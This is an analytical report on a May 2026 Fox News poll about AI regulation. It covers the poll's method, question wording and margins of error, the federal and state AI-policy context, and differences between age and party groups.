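# The May 2026 Fox News Poll on AI Regulation

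## What is the Fox News Poll, and what AI rules did the United States have in May 2026?

In a Fox News Poll of US registered voters in May 2026, 78% said it was extremely or very urgent for the government to address the regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). When voters had to choose, 80% wanted regulation to protect the public even if it slowed innovation, and 19% wanted it to promote innovation even if that put the public at more risk.

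The interviews ran from 15 to 18 May, and Fox News published the AI results on 28 May. This gap matters more than usual because federal AI policy was changing from week to week that month. Some of the events readers knew about when they saw the results happened after voters had answered.

### Who runs the poll and who answers it

The Fox News Poll is a national survey that the television network publishes most months. Beacon Research, a Democratic firm, and Shaw & Company Research, a Republican firm, direct it jointly, and Braun Research of Princeton, New Jersey, does the interviewing. Having a pollster from each party in charge of the questions makes wording that favors one party less likely, but it protects less against wording that biases answers in a way neither party minds.

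The Fox News Poll surveyed registered voters nationwide, not just Fox viewers. Fox News (2026) described the method in the poll's topline, the document that gives each question's exact wording and the result for the whole sample. The pollsters drew 1,002 names at random from a national voter file, a list of registered voters compiled from public records. The poll therefore leaves out adults who are not registered to vote and includes some registered voters who will not turn out. Of the respondents, 41% were Democrats or leaned Democratic, 40% were Republicans or leaned Republican, and 61% disapproved of President Donald Trump's performance.

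Live interviewers reached 635 respondents on cellphones and 109 on landlines. The other 258 completed the questionnaire online through a link sent by text message. The voter file comes from the data company Aristotle, according to Fox News's general methodology statement (2026), and each state's share of the sample matches its share of voters. Interviewers call an unanswered number six times on average before the survey closes. Registered voters whose phone numbers are missing from the file cannot be selected.

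Some groups are more likely than others to answer polls. Pollsters correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population. If voters under 30 made up 10% of respondents but 15% of the electorate, each of their answers would count one and a half times. The Fox News Poll weights by age, race, education and area, but not by party, so if one party's supporters are more willing to respond in a given week, that imbalance stays in the results.

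Even a well-weighted sample can differ from the population by chance. The margin of sampling error is how far chance would normally move a result in either direction. For all 1,002 respondents, it is plus or minus 3 percentage points at 95% confidence, and it is wider for groups within the sample. Fox News reports results for these groups in crosstabs, tables that split a question's results by age, party or some other trait, but it only shows groups with at least 100 respondents. Its news story on the AI findings (Fox News, 2026) uses these splits to compare voters under 30 with those aged 65 and over.

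The AI results were delayed because the network releases its polls in installments. It published this one in four, beginning on 20 May with Trump's ratings, the economy and the war in Iran. The six AI questions, numbers 50 to 55 on the questionnaire, came last.

### Federal law and the dispute over state laws

None of the six poll questions described existing AI rules. Congress had passed no general statute on AI, and the law firm Reed Smith (2026) wrote that spring that the country still lacked a comprehensive federal system of AI regulation. Another firm, Steptoe (2026), keeps a selective tracker of AI bills in Congress, which on 4 May 2026 listed only one enacted law, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025. According to an earlier edition of the tracker (Steptoe, 2026), the act makes it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images without consent and gives platforms 48 hours after notice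 to remove them. Ordinary laws on matters such as fraud and consumer protection also applied to AI companies.

Presidents had instead used executive orders, which are instructions to federal agencies that the next president can withdraw. Joe Biden's order required AI developers to give the government the results of their internal safety tests before releasing new models, and Trump revoked it on his first day back in office, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).

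Because there was so little federal AI law, most of the argument in 2025 and early 2026 was about the states. The central legal idea was federal preemption, in which a national rule overrides or blocks state laws on the same subject. Congress can preempt state laws with a strict national standard, with a light one, or by forbidding states to act without setting any standard of its own.

In 2025 some Republicans in Congress tried something close to the last of these by putting a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into a large tax and budget bill. Under later versions of the provision, states that kept enforcing their AI laws would lose access to a federal fund for expanding broadband. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove the provision on 1 July 2025 (Bloomberg, *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill*, 2025). Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Republican,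 introduced the amendment to remove it. Opponents of the moratorium included 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, a statement that praises Cantwell's role. The vote left states free to pass AI laws but did not create any federal rule.

On 29 September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, which covers developers of "frontier" models, the largest and most capable AI systems. The California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) gave federal inaction as one reason for the law. Large developers must publish a framework describing how they apply national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. Companies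 and members of the public can report serious safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law also protects employees who disclose significant dangers, and the state attorney general can seek civil penalties from companies that do not comply. It took effect on 1 January 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes it as the first state law of its kind.

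Between the signing and that date, Trump tried to achieve by executive order part of what the Senate had refused. The order of 11 December 2025, printed in the Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), called for a "minimally burdensome national standard" and set several agencies to work against state laws:

- The attorney general was to set up a task force within 30 days whose only job was to challenge state AI laws in court.
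- The Commerce Department was to publish a list of "onerous" state laws within 90 days. States on the list would lose eligibility for part of the broadband money, as far as federal law allowed.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
- White House advisers were to draft a preemption bill for Congress, leaving alone state laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI.

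The order singled out a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". The administration said the law might force models to give false results. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, but the administration could use this one to threaten states with lawsuits and the loss of grants. The California law still went into force three weeks later.

New York also went ahead despite Trump's order. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act a week later, on 19 December, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). She had already agreed on amendments with the legislature, and signed them on 27 March 2026. These brought the act close to California's, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The act applies to models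 trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heaviest duties apply to developers with at least $500 million in yearly revenue. These companies must publish how they manage "catastrophic risk", which the act defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

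New York's law is stricter than California's in places. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California, and fines run from $1 million for a first violation up to $3 million for later ones. The amended New York act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so California's was the only one of the two state laws on frontier models in force when Fox conducted its poll. Both laws rely mainly on disclosure. Companies must publish safety plans and report accidents, but they do not need government permission to release a model.

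On 20 March 2026, in its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens" and to bar states from regulating AI development at all. The bar on regulating development would cover the core of the California and New York acts, and Davis Wright Tremaine named both as likely targets. States would keep their general laws against fraud and those protecting children and consumers, their zoning powers, and control over how their own agencies use AI. The White House also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI, leaving existing agencies to handle it in their own fields alongside industry-led standards.

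The document was a list of proposals with no legal force. According to *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's policy research center CSET, it was neither a regulation nor an executive order and gave federal agencies no instructions. Two days before it appeared, Blackburn had released a draft bill that followed many of the same priorities but differed on copyright and developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2026). Congress had enacted neither the proposals nor the bill when the Fox interviews began.

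### The plan to test models before release

The administration had mostly argued for fewer rules. In the weeks just before the poll, it began to consider a rule on pre-release testing, which means checking an advanced AI model for dangerous abilities before the public can use it. The administration's supporters in the industry disliked the idea.

The cause was Mythos, a model that Anthropic previewed in April 2026. Anthropic showed that it could quickly find and exploit security flaws that had sat in widely used software for decades, and gave only a handful of partner companies access. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was weighing an executive order that could include a government review of new models, according to Bloomberg's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). The same day, Axios reported on a related plan for the Pentagon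 to lead safety tests of models that federal, state and local governments use. A White House official dismissed talk of possible orders as speculation.

Two days later, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, confirmed the idea on television. He said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would reach the public only after "they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Federal News Network's *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a drug off the market, but no US agency had comparable power over an AI model.

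The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. On 5 May 2026, its parent agency, NIST, announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. By then, the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards weakened or removed so that evaluators could see what the models were capable of. The center had few resources for this work. Federal News Network cited an estimate by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, of about 30 staff and $30 million in funding since 2024.

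The testing plan was therefore public before Fox's first interview. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, surveyed Republican voters on 8–10 May for its *National Tracking Poll* (2026), and introduced one question by telling them that White House officials had announced Trump was considering such tests. Some of Fox's respondents had probably heard of the plan too, but Fox did not ask, so nobody can say how many. Those who knew of it from Hassett's remark could easily have expected the tests to be compulsory.

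### News between the interviews and publication

The White House had drafted a much milder order. It briefed leading AI companies on the order on 19 May, the day after interviewing ended, according to Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing a report by the news site The Information. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described a leaked draft under which developers could choose to give the government early access to a model so that it could find and patch security holes. The draft expressly ruled out any mandatory license or permit. Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the signing about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying to Washington. Trump told reporters that parts of the order might get in the way of the country's lead over China.

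Days before the canceled signing, the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other figures in Trump's movement urged the president to make testing mandatory. A few of Fox's respondents may have known of this appeal, but the company briefing and the cancellation came too late for any respondent to know of them.

Pope Leo XIV's call for AI regulation also came after the poll. On 25 May the Vatican released his first encyclical, a formal teaching letter, which asked AI developers to work for the common good over profit (Winfield, Huamani and Santalucia, 2026). It also called for "robust legal frameworks" and "independent oversight" (Mississippi Free Press, 2026). Leo signed the letter on 15 May, the day Fox's interviews began, but Axios' *5 ways Pope Leo says AI could warp humanity* (2026) reports that it stayed unpublished for another ten days, so it was not what led 78% of voters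 to call AI regulation urgent. Fox's online story about the poll opens with a video on Leo's warning to Silicon Valley, but the video has no connection with the survey.

Federal policy changed again within a week of publication. Daily, Halse and colleagues (2026) recorded in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* that Trump signed an order on 2 June on government engagement with advanced models before their release. Two days later, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft federal AI law.

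## What exactly were voters asked, and what did they answer?

The AI questions came near the end of a 56-question survey, after questions on Trump, gas prices, the war in Iran, the value of college and several other subjects. Fox asked first how urgent AI regulation was, then who should be responsible for it, what it should prioritize, and whether the United States should coordinate it with other countries. The table gives the full-sample results from the topline that Fox News published on 28 May.

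| Number | What Fox asked | Answers | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | How urgent it is "for the government to address artificial intelligence regulation" | Extremely 40%, very 37%, not very 18%, not at all 4% | None |
| 51–53 | How much responsibility the tech industry should have for regulating AI | A great deal 54%, some 31%, not much 8%, none at all 7% | None |
| 51–53 | The same, for the federal government | A great deal 51%, some 34%, not much 9%, none at all 6% | None |
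| 51–53 | The same, for state governments | A great deal 39%, some 42%, not much 11%, none at all 8% | None |
| 54 | What AI regulation should prioritize | "Protecting public interests, even if it slows innovation" 80%; "Promoting innovation, even if it increases risks to the public" 19% | Under 0.5% |
| 55 | Whether the US should coordinate AI regulations with other countries or act independently | Coordinate 51%, act independently 49% | Under 0.5% |

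### Urgency

Fox counts "extremely" and "very" as urgent, and "not very" and "not at all" as not urgent. It offered no middle answer, such as "somewhat urgent", so voters with moderate views had to choose one side or the other.

The first two answers add up to 77%, but Fox published a total of 78% because the pollsters calculate totals from unrounded figures. For example, if 40.3% had answered "extremely" and 37.4% "very", those figures would round down to 40% and 37%, but their total of 77.7% would round up to 78%. According to a note in the topline, totals can be one point above or below the sum of their parts. In the same poll, 52% held the Trump administration's policies very responsible for gas prices and 27% somewhat responsible, but the published total is 78%, one point below the sum.

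The unrounded total for the sample was between 77.5% and 78%. It must have been at least 77.5% to round up to 78%, and it cannot have exceeded 78% because the published 40% and 37% can represent at most 40.5% and 37.5%. That makes 78% a better figure to quote than 77%.

The question did not specify what the government should do. Voters who wanted Washington to license AI models and voters who wanted Congress to override state AI laws could both call the matter urgent. The 78% also does not show where AI ranks among voters' concerns, because Fox did not ask about the urgency of any other issue in the questions it has published.

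### Responsibility

Fox asked separately about the tech industry, the federal government and state governments, in random order. Respondents could assign a great deal of responsibility to all three, or none to any of them, so the results do not show which one voters would choose if they could pick only one.

In total, 85% of voters said the tech industry should have "a great deal" or "some" responsibility, 85% said the same of the federal government, and 81% said it of the states. These figures imply that at least 70% gave at least some responsibility to both the industry and the federal government, and that about half or more gave at least some to all three. Only 6% said the federal government should have no responsibility at all, so at most 6% can have given that answer for all three.

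Most voters wanted the states to have a role, but fewer wanted them to have a leading one. The states were only four points behind the federal government and the industry on the combined figure, but on "a great deal" they trailed the federal government by 12 points and the industry by 15.

Below these results, Fox reprinted a December 2025 question that asked voters whom they trusted most to regulate AI. Unlike the May questions, it asked about trust and required a single choice, so the two sets of answers cannot show a change of opinion over the five months. The topline gives no earlier results for any of the six May questions.

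### Public protection, innovation and other countries

The question on priorities is a forced-choice trade-off question. Respondents had to rank public protection against innovation, with no middle or "not sure" option. Each position came with a downside, introduced by the words "even if".

Interviewers varied which position came first, so that neither would benefit from the order. If a respondent answered "both", the interviewer replied "Well, if you had to pick …". The 80% therefore includes anyone who first said "both" and then picked that position. Fox did not publish their number, which would have helped show how firmly voters hold this view.

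The format does not always produce such a lopsided result. Earlier in the same survey, Fox asked a similar question about welfare, again using the words "even if" to attach a drawback to each side. On that question, 56% put paying everyone who is eligible first and 43% put preventing fraud first. Voters were much less divided over AI, though the particular drawbacks Fox chose may also partly explain the difference.

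Voters widely agreed on protecting the public, but they were almost evenly divided on whether the United States should coordinate AI regulations with other countries (51%) or act independently (49%). Fox again asked for one of two answers and pressed those who said "both". The gap is too small to show which side had a majority among all registered voters.

Almost nobody answered "don't know" to any of the six AI questions, probably more because of how Fox now conducts its interviews than because voters had firm opinions about AI regulation. Such answers were similarly rare on nearly every other question in the survey. On Trump's handling of foreign policy, the share of respondents with no answer fell from 7% in April 2025 to under 0.5% in May 2026. Equally few had no answer in May 2026 on whether to enlarge the Supreme Court.

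### How the news story differs from the questionnaire

Balara (2026) reported the results on the Fox News website in *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*. Most people who heard about the poll probably learned of it from this story or others based on it. The story's percentages match the topline, but its descriptions of the questions are not always accurate.

The most important difference concerns the urgency result. Balara wrote that most voters think it urgent for "the federal government" to address AI regulation, but Fox had asked only about "the government". Some respondents may have been thinking of their state government, or of government in general. The distinction mattered in May 2026 because the White House was asking Congress to block many state AI laws, and the main dispute in AI policy was whether the federal government or the states should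 act. The 78% result doesn't support either side. The questions on responsibility are better evidence, and in those, large majorities gave a role to both the federal government and the states.

The story also leaves out the two "even if" clauses, which gave the downside of each answer in the question on priorities. Balara reported only that 80% favored "protecting public interests" and 19% "promoting innovation", which readers could take as a simple preference for one good thing over another. The full wording makes the 80% more informative, because those voters accepted slower innovation, at least in principle. It also helps explain why only 19% chose innovation, since few people are likely to pick an answer that openly includes more risk to the public.

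On responsibility, Balara gave only the shares who answered "a great deal": 54% for the tech industry, 51% for the federal government and 39% for the states. The story left out another 42% who wanted the states to have some responsibility. Voters rated each one separately, but Balara wrote that slightly more voters say responsibility "should fall to the tech side", as if they had chosen between industry and government. How much of the three-point gap between industry and the federal government chance could explain depends on how many people gave the same answer about both, which the topline does not show. If the two answers were unrelated, the gap would be within its margin of error of about four points.

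Balara concluded that voters "largely agree AI regulation is needed". That is a reasonable reading, but Fox never asked whether AI should be regulated. In its question on priorities, Fox took regulation as given and asked only what it should aim for.

### The questions Fox held back

Fox left seven questions, numbers 43 to 49, out of the 28 May topline, stating only that it is holding all other results for future release. These questions came immediately before the ones on AI. If they were also about AI, they could have influenced the answers that followed. Fox warns that question order can affect results.

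The seven questions before question 50 were probably not about AI. Fox's interviewers mark a change of subject with a short phrase, such as "Turning to Iran…" or "On another topic…", and they say "Thinking about AI…" just before question 50. That would be an odd place for the phrase if the previous seven questions had also been about AI. This evidence is only indirect, and it is unclear whether Fox has since published the seven questions.

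Fox sometimes holds back poll questions for later release. Fox News (2025) released three questions from its 13–16 June 2025 poll on 30 June, two weeks after the interviews ended, and was still holding others back. For its April 2026 poll, a month before the AI questions, Fox News (2026) released all 73 questions over two days.

### How Fox chose and interviewed the voters

Fox draws landline and cellphone numbers separately from the voter file, and the pollsters remove duplicates. Participants must also confirm that they are registered. Just before elections, Fox sometimes narrows its sample to likely voters, using questions about past voting and interest in the campaign. The May results are for registered voters as a whole.

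The 258 people who answered online, about a quarter of the sample, were invited by text message rather than volunteering through a website. According to Fox News's general methodology statement, the pollsters text a single-use link to a random part of the cellphone sample. People who complete the survey this way are then removed from the call list.

Online respondents have no interviewer to keep them attentive, so Fox includes a question to check that they are reading and looks for people who finish unusually fast or repeatedly give the same answer. The wording can differ slightly between the online and telephone versions. This could matter for the questions on priorities and on other countries, where interviewers pressed people who said "both", but the topline includes only one version of each question.

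During the interviews, Fox applies quotas of 53% women and 47% men, with further quotas for each region. Afterwards it applies the weights where necessary, using targets from voter files, the Census Bureau's American Community Survey and a large survey of voters that Fox uses in its election coverage.

Fox neither sets quotas for party nor weights by it. Of the May respondents, 33% were solid Democrats and 8% leaned Democratic, while 34% were solid Republicans and 6% leaned Republican. The remaining 19% were independents or named another party. This split was normal for Fox. In its polls since April 2025, each party's share, including leaners, has stayed between 40% and 43%.

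An unusual mix of parties in the sample would have changed the main result very little. Balara reported that 83% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans put protecting the public first. If the correct sample had five points fewer Democrats and five points more Republicans, the 80% would fall by only about 0.3 points. The same correction would matter more for the question on other countries, where six in ten Democrats wanted to coordinate and six in ten Republicans wanted to act independently. It would take about one point off the 51% who wanted to coordinate, leaving the country evenly split.

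## Which differences between voters are real?

The youngest and oldest voters in the May poll differed widely on AI regulation. Among voters under 30, 69% called it urgent, compared with 84% of those aged 65 and over. Only 66% of the younger group said it should put protecting the public ahead of innovation, compared with 88% of the older group. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers on protecting the public but split over working with other countries. Fox probably interviewed fewer than 200 people in some of these groups, so chance could explain the smaller gaps.

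### How the margin works

For a simple random sample, the margin of sampling error at 95% confidence is:

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Here p is the share of respondents who gave a particular answer, written as a fraction, and n is the number of respondents. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a sample's result typically falls from the true figure. About 95% of random samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of the true figure.

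For a result of 50% among all 1,002 respondents, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,002), or about 3.1 percentage points, which Fox prints as "plus or minus 3." The margin is widest at 50% and shrinks as a result moves toward 0% or 100%. For the 78% who called regulation urgent, it is 2.6 points, which puts the true figure between about 75% and 81%.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a sample a quarter as large has twice the margin. For 150 people who split evenly, the margin is 8 points.

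A gap between two groups needs its own calculation, since chance can move both figures:

1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

The margin of error for a gap between two groups is larger than either group's own margin but smaller than the two added together, because chance rarely pushes both figures far in opposite directions. People often mistakenly compare such a gap with the 3-point margin for the whole sample, which makes small differences look more reliable than they are.

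Weighting widens all these margins, because counting some people's answers more than others' reduces precision in the same way as surveying fewer people. Statisticians measure this loss with the "design effect". In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 1,330 adults, the design effect was 1.68, so the sample was about as precise as an unweighted one of 790. The margin is multiplied by the square root of the design effect, which made it 30% wider in this survey.

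Other pollsters report similar losses of precision. Quinnipiac University (2026) gave a margin of error of 4.1 points for 963 registered voters in July, compared with 3.2 by the simple formula. AIPI's *AI Crosstabs* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters, has a margin of 4.2 points, compared with 3.1 by the formula. AP-NORC (2026), which interviewed people in the same week as Fox, published a margin of 5.9 points for its 412 Republicans, compared with 4.8 by the formula.

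Fox's 3-point margin of error appears not to allow for weighting, since the simple formula already gives 3.1. Fox News calls its weights "minor" in its methodology statement, so weighting may well add less than 30% to the margin. Adding the full 30% is therefore a cautious test, and it raises the margin for the whole sample to about 4 points.

### Which gaps pass

The May topline does not give the size of each age group, but two later Fox polls allow an estimate. In July 2026, Fox News (2026) interviewed an extra 200 voters under 30, which brought that group to 350, so a normal sample would have about 150. The published crosstabs for Fox's September poll of 1,211 voters give margins of error of 6.5 points for those under 30 and 6 points for those aged 65 and over. Calculating group sizes from those margins and scaling them down to the May sample gives roughly 190 voters under 30 and 220 aged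 65 and over.

The calculations below assume 150 voters under 30, the lower estimate, and 220 aged 65 and over. Both numbers are inferences. Applying the topline's party shares to the whole sample gives about 411 Democrats, 401 Republicans and 190 independents, counting people who lean toward a party as members. The story on the poll gave the party split on other countries only as "6 in 10", so those gaps are approximate.

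| Comparison | Gap in points | Simple margin | Margin plus 30% | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation is urgent: 65 and over (84%), under 30 (69%) | 15 | 8.8 | 11.5 | Clear |
| Protect the public: 65 and over (88%), under 30 (66%) | 22 | 8.7 | 11.3 | Clear |
| Coordinate with other countries: 65 and over (54%), under 30 (49%) | 5 | 10.4 | 13.5 | Could be chance |
| Protect the public: Democrats (83%), Republicans (77%) | 6 | 5.5 | 7.1 | Borderline |
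| Protect the public: independents (82%), Republicans (77%) | 5 | 6.8 | 8.9 | Could be chance |
| Protect the public: Democrats (83%), independents (82%) | 1 | 6.6 | 8.5 | Could be chance |
| Coordinate: Democrats (about 60%), Republicans (about 40%) | About 20 | 6.7 | 8.8 | Clear |
| Coordinate: independents (50%), either party | About 10 | 8.6 | 11.1 | Borderline |

The group sizes are estimates, but both large age gaps would exceed the simple margin of error even if each group had only 100 people, the fewest for which Fox publishes results. That margin would be under 12 points for both questions. The margin would be about as large as the urgency gap only under the harshest assumptions, which are 100 people in each group and 30% added to the margin for weighting.

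With the wider margins, the true difference could be anywhere from about 4 to 26 points on urgency, and from about 11 to 33 on protecting the public. Older voters were very probably keener on both, but the 15-point gap on urgency is only a rough estimate.

News stories also naturally report the largest gaps between groups, some of which may be due to chance. Fox's September crosstabs split voters into 40 overlapping groups, which allows hundreds of comparisons across several questions. About one in twenty would exceed its margin of error even if no real differences existed. The gap on protecting the public is large enough to be convincing despite this selection. Even with the wider margin, chance would produce a gap that size less than once in a thousand samples, compared with about once in a hundred for the gap on urgency. The urgency gap adds less support than it might seem to, because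 the same people answered both questions. If Fox happened to reach an unusually relaxed set of young voters that weekend, this would have affected both results.

Even so, majorities of voters under 30 gave the more cautious answer each time. With the 30% added, the lower end of their range is about 59% on urgency and 56% on protecting the public.

The poll is weak evidence that the parties differ on protecting the public. Balara wrote that Democrats and independents were "somewhat more likely" than Republicans to choose it. The gap between Democrats and Republicans just passes the simple test but fails the cautious one, and the gap between independents and Republicans fails both. Any real difference is probably small, and most Republicans are on the same side as most Democrats.

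That closeness does not extend to every question about regulating AI. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, 88% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans said the government was not doing enough to regulate AI. Unlike Fox's question on priorities, that question asked people to judge a government run by a Republican president, which probably widened the gap between the parties.

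The parties clearly disagreed on other countries. Even if "6 in 10" meant only 57% on each side, the gap would be 14 points, well outside the margin of error. Independents split 50–50, which put them between the two parties, but the poll included too few of them to be sure that they differ from either.

Among all voters, 51–49 is a tie. Each figure has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the true share who wanted to coordinate could be from 48% to 54%. The margin on the two-point lead is about twice as large, or 6 points, because every voter who switches sides changes the lead by two votes. Fox News (2026) applied the same standard a month earlier, when it described a 51–46 result on which party would handle AI better as within the margin of error.

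The same rule casts doubt on one of the age findings. Balara reported that voters aged 65 and over favored coordination by 9 points, 54% to 45%. In a group of about 220 people, a lead has to be around 13 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance, so older voters may have been evenly divided too.

### Why did young voters seem more cautious in December?

Young voters were less insistent on regulation than older voters in May, which looks odd next to Fox's own poll from five months earlier. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that voters under 30 were more likely than those aged 65 and over to prefer careful development to rapid development. Young voters were also more pessimistic about the economic effects. Of those under 30, 54% expected AI to increase income inequality, compared with 33% of the oldest group, a gap that exceeds even the wider margin of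 error. Over two years, worry about AI had risen 13 points among the young and 7 points among all voters.

Small samples could explain part of this discrepancy, but only in the December results, because the May gaps are too large to dismiss. Balara gave no figures for the age difference on careful development. With groups of this size, the difference would have needed to be at least 8 points, or about 11 after allowing for weighting, to be distinguishable from chance. Young and old voters may have felt much the same about the pace of AI in December, which would make the discrepancy smaller but still leave a large gap in May with no sign of it five months earlier.

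Quinnipiac's March poll falls between the two Fox polls and is the best available check. Its interviewers called landlines and cellphones, as most of Fox's did. Its youngest group, "Gen Z", covers adults born in 1997 or later, which is almost the same group as Fox's voters under 30. Fox's oldest group overlaps both Quinnipiac's Baby Boomers (born 1946–1964) and its Silent Generation (born 1928–1945).

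| Quinnipiac, March 2026 | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Boomers | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government is not doing enough to regulate AI | 78% | 75% | 76% | 74% | 55% |
| Government is doing enough | 13% | 16% | 13% | 11% | 9% |
| No opinion on this | 8% | 8% | 11% | 15% | 36% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | 78% | 81% | 79% | 82% | 72% |
| AI will reduce the number of jobs | 81% | 71% | 67% | 66% | 57% |
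| Ban all AI-generated images and audio in political ads | 43% | 37% | 41% | 36% | 22% |

Gen Z was about as likely as Boomers to want more from the government on AI. It was the most pessimistic generation about jobs and the most opposed to military uses of AI. 69% of Gen Z were against letting the military use AI to select targets, compared with 32% of the Silent Generation. The differences on regulation among the four younger generations are too small to rank them, so the poll does not show that Gen Z wants more regulation than its parents do, though it makes it unlikely that young people want much less.

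The low figure for the Silent Generation comes mostly from people with no opinion. Among those who gave one, 86% said the government was not doing enough, the same as in Gen Z. Hardly anyone in Fox's May poll said "don't know", but its format is unlikely to have created the 15-point age gap by pushing undecided older voters toward regulation. Even if everyone without an opinion in the Quinnipiac poll had said the government was doing too little, the figures would be 89% for Boomers and 86% for Gen Z, a gap of only 3 points.

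Differences between the questions are a more promising explanation. In December, Fox asked voters to weigh careful development against staying ahead of countries like China. In May, it asked how urgent it was for the government to act, and then asked voters to weigh public protection against innovation. A person can want companies to slow down without thinking government regulation is the most urgent remedy. Some evidence suggests that young voters thought this way. Balara reported that in December younger voters leaned toward letting the tech industry monitor its own creations, while those 65 and over preferred Congress. Quinnipiac asked whether the government was doing enough, which lets people express dissatisfaction without saying how urgent the matter is. Older voters might also call almost any problem more urgent than younger voters do, and the published results cannot rule this out.

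This account fits the urgency result better than the result on priorities. The question on priorities did not ask who should regulate AI, so preferring industry over Congress would not obviously affect how voters answered it. The word "innovation" may have influenced their answers more. Balara's December report found that voters under 30 were three times as likely as the oldest voters to use AI at least monthly, and people who use a technology have more to lose if it improves slowly.

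Polls that compare users with non-users give this idea only limited support. The think tank Third Way found a large difference in outlook, with 57% of daily users expecting AI to be good for society. But in Third Way's *Proceed with Caution*, only 3% of daily users said no regulation was needed, compared with 5% of occasional users and 6% of non-users. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published in October, found that even the heaviest users wanted more regulation, as did majorities in every generation. So using AI does not seem to turn people against regulation. It could still make them less willing to give up innovation for it, but neither finding tests that.

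Familiarity with AI doesn't reliably make people less worried about it. In Quinnipiac's poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Gen Z was the generation most likely to feel they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, at 64%, and was also the most pessimistic about the job market.

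The remaining possibility is that young voters changed their minds during the spring. CBS News (2026) found a hint of this when it surveyed 2,064 adults on 13–15 May, finishing on the day Fox began. Younger people were somewhat less likely than older ones to expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, the reverse of what Quinnipiac had found in March. But the two pollsters used different samples and methods, and a real reversal in eight weeks would be surprising. Older voters could have changed their minds instead, perhaps after the news about Anthropic's Mythos model in April. Fox had not asked any of its May questions before, so its polls cannot show a change in either group.

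Different questions and a December gap that may have been small or nonexistent explain the puzzle better than a change in opinion does. The age gap on public protection and innovation is the most likely to reflect a lasting difference, because it is larger than the gap on urgency and young people's heavier use of AI could plausibly explain it. But it rests on perhaps 150 young voters in a single poll. To find out whether use is the reason, a pollster would have to ask a larger sample of young people about the same trade-off and compare frequent AI users with people of the same age who rarely use it.

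## Would other wording have given a different answer?

Other wording would probably have changed both headline figures, but the preference for protecting the public is much less sensitive to wording than the finding that 78% called regulation urgent. In five polls that set caution against speed or innovation in different terms, between 68% and 80% favored caution. The urgency figure depends heavily on where Fox drew the line between "urgent" and "not urgent".

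### A scale with no "somewhat"

Fox News offered no middle answer on urgency, so the 78% includes every voter with a moderate view who chose "urgent" over "not urgent". But the question's opening words, "How urgent, if at all", made it slightly easier to say that the matter was not urgent.

Survey researchers measure wording effects with split-ballot tests, in which random halves of a sample answer different versions of a question. If the halves differ by more than chance would explain, researchers attribute the difference to the wording. *The Effects of Offering a Middle Response Option with Opinion Questions* (Kalton, Roberts and Holt, 1980) reports six such tests of a neutral middle answer. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) reviews many wording effects, including those of middle options, "don't know" answers and the order of the alternatives.

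A middle option might attract people who have no opinion, or who lean one way but don't want the effort of working out which. *Middle alternatives revisited* discusses this worry. "Somewhat urgent" would also not be neutral. Anyone who picks it still sees some urgency, so a pollster could defend counting it on either side.

That choice can matter a lot. Suppose half of the 37% who said "very" and half of the 18% who said "not very" would have preferred "somewhat". The top two answers would then add up to about 59% and the top three to about 86%, and Fox could have published either number with voters' opinions unchanged.

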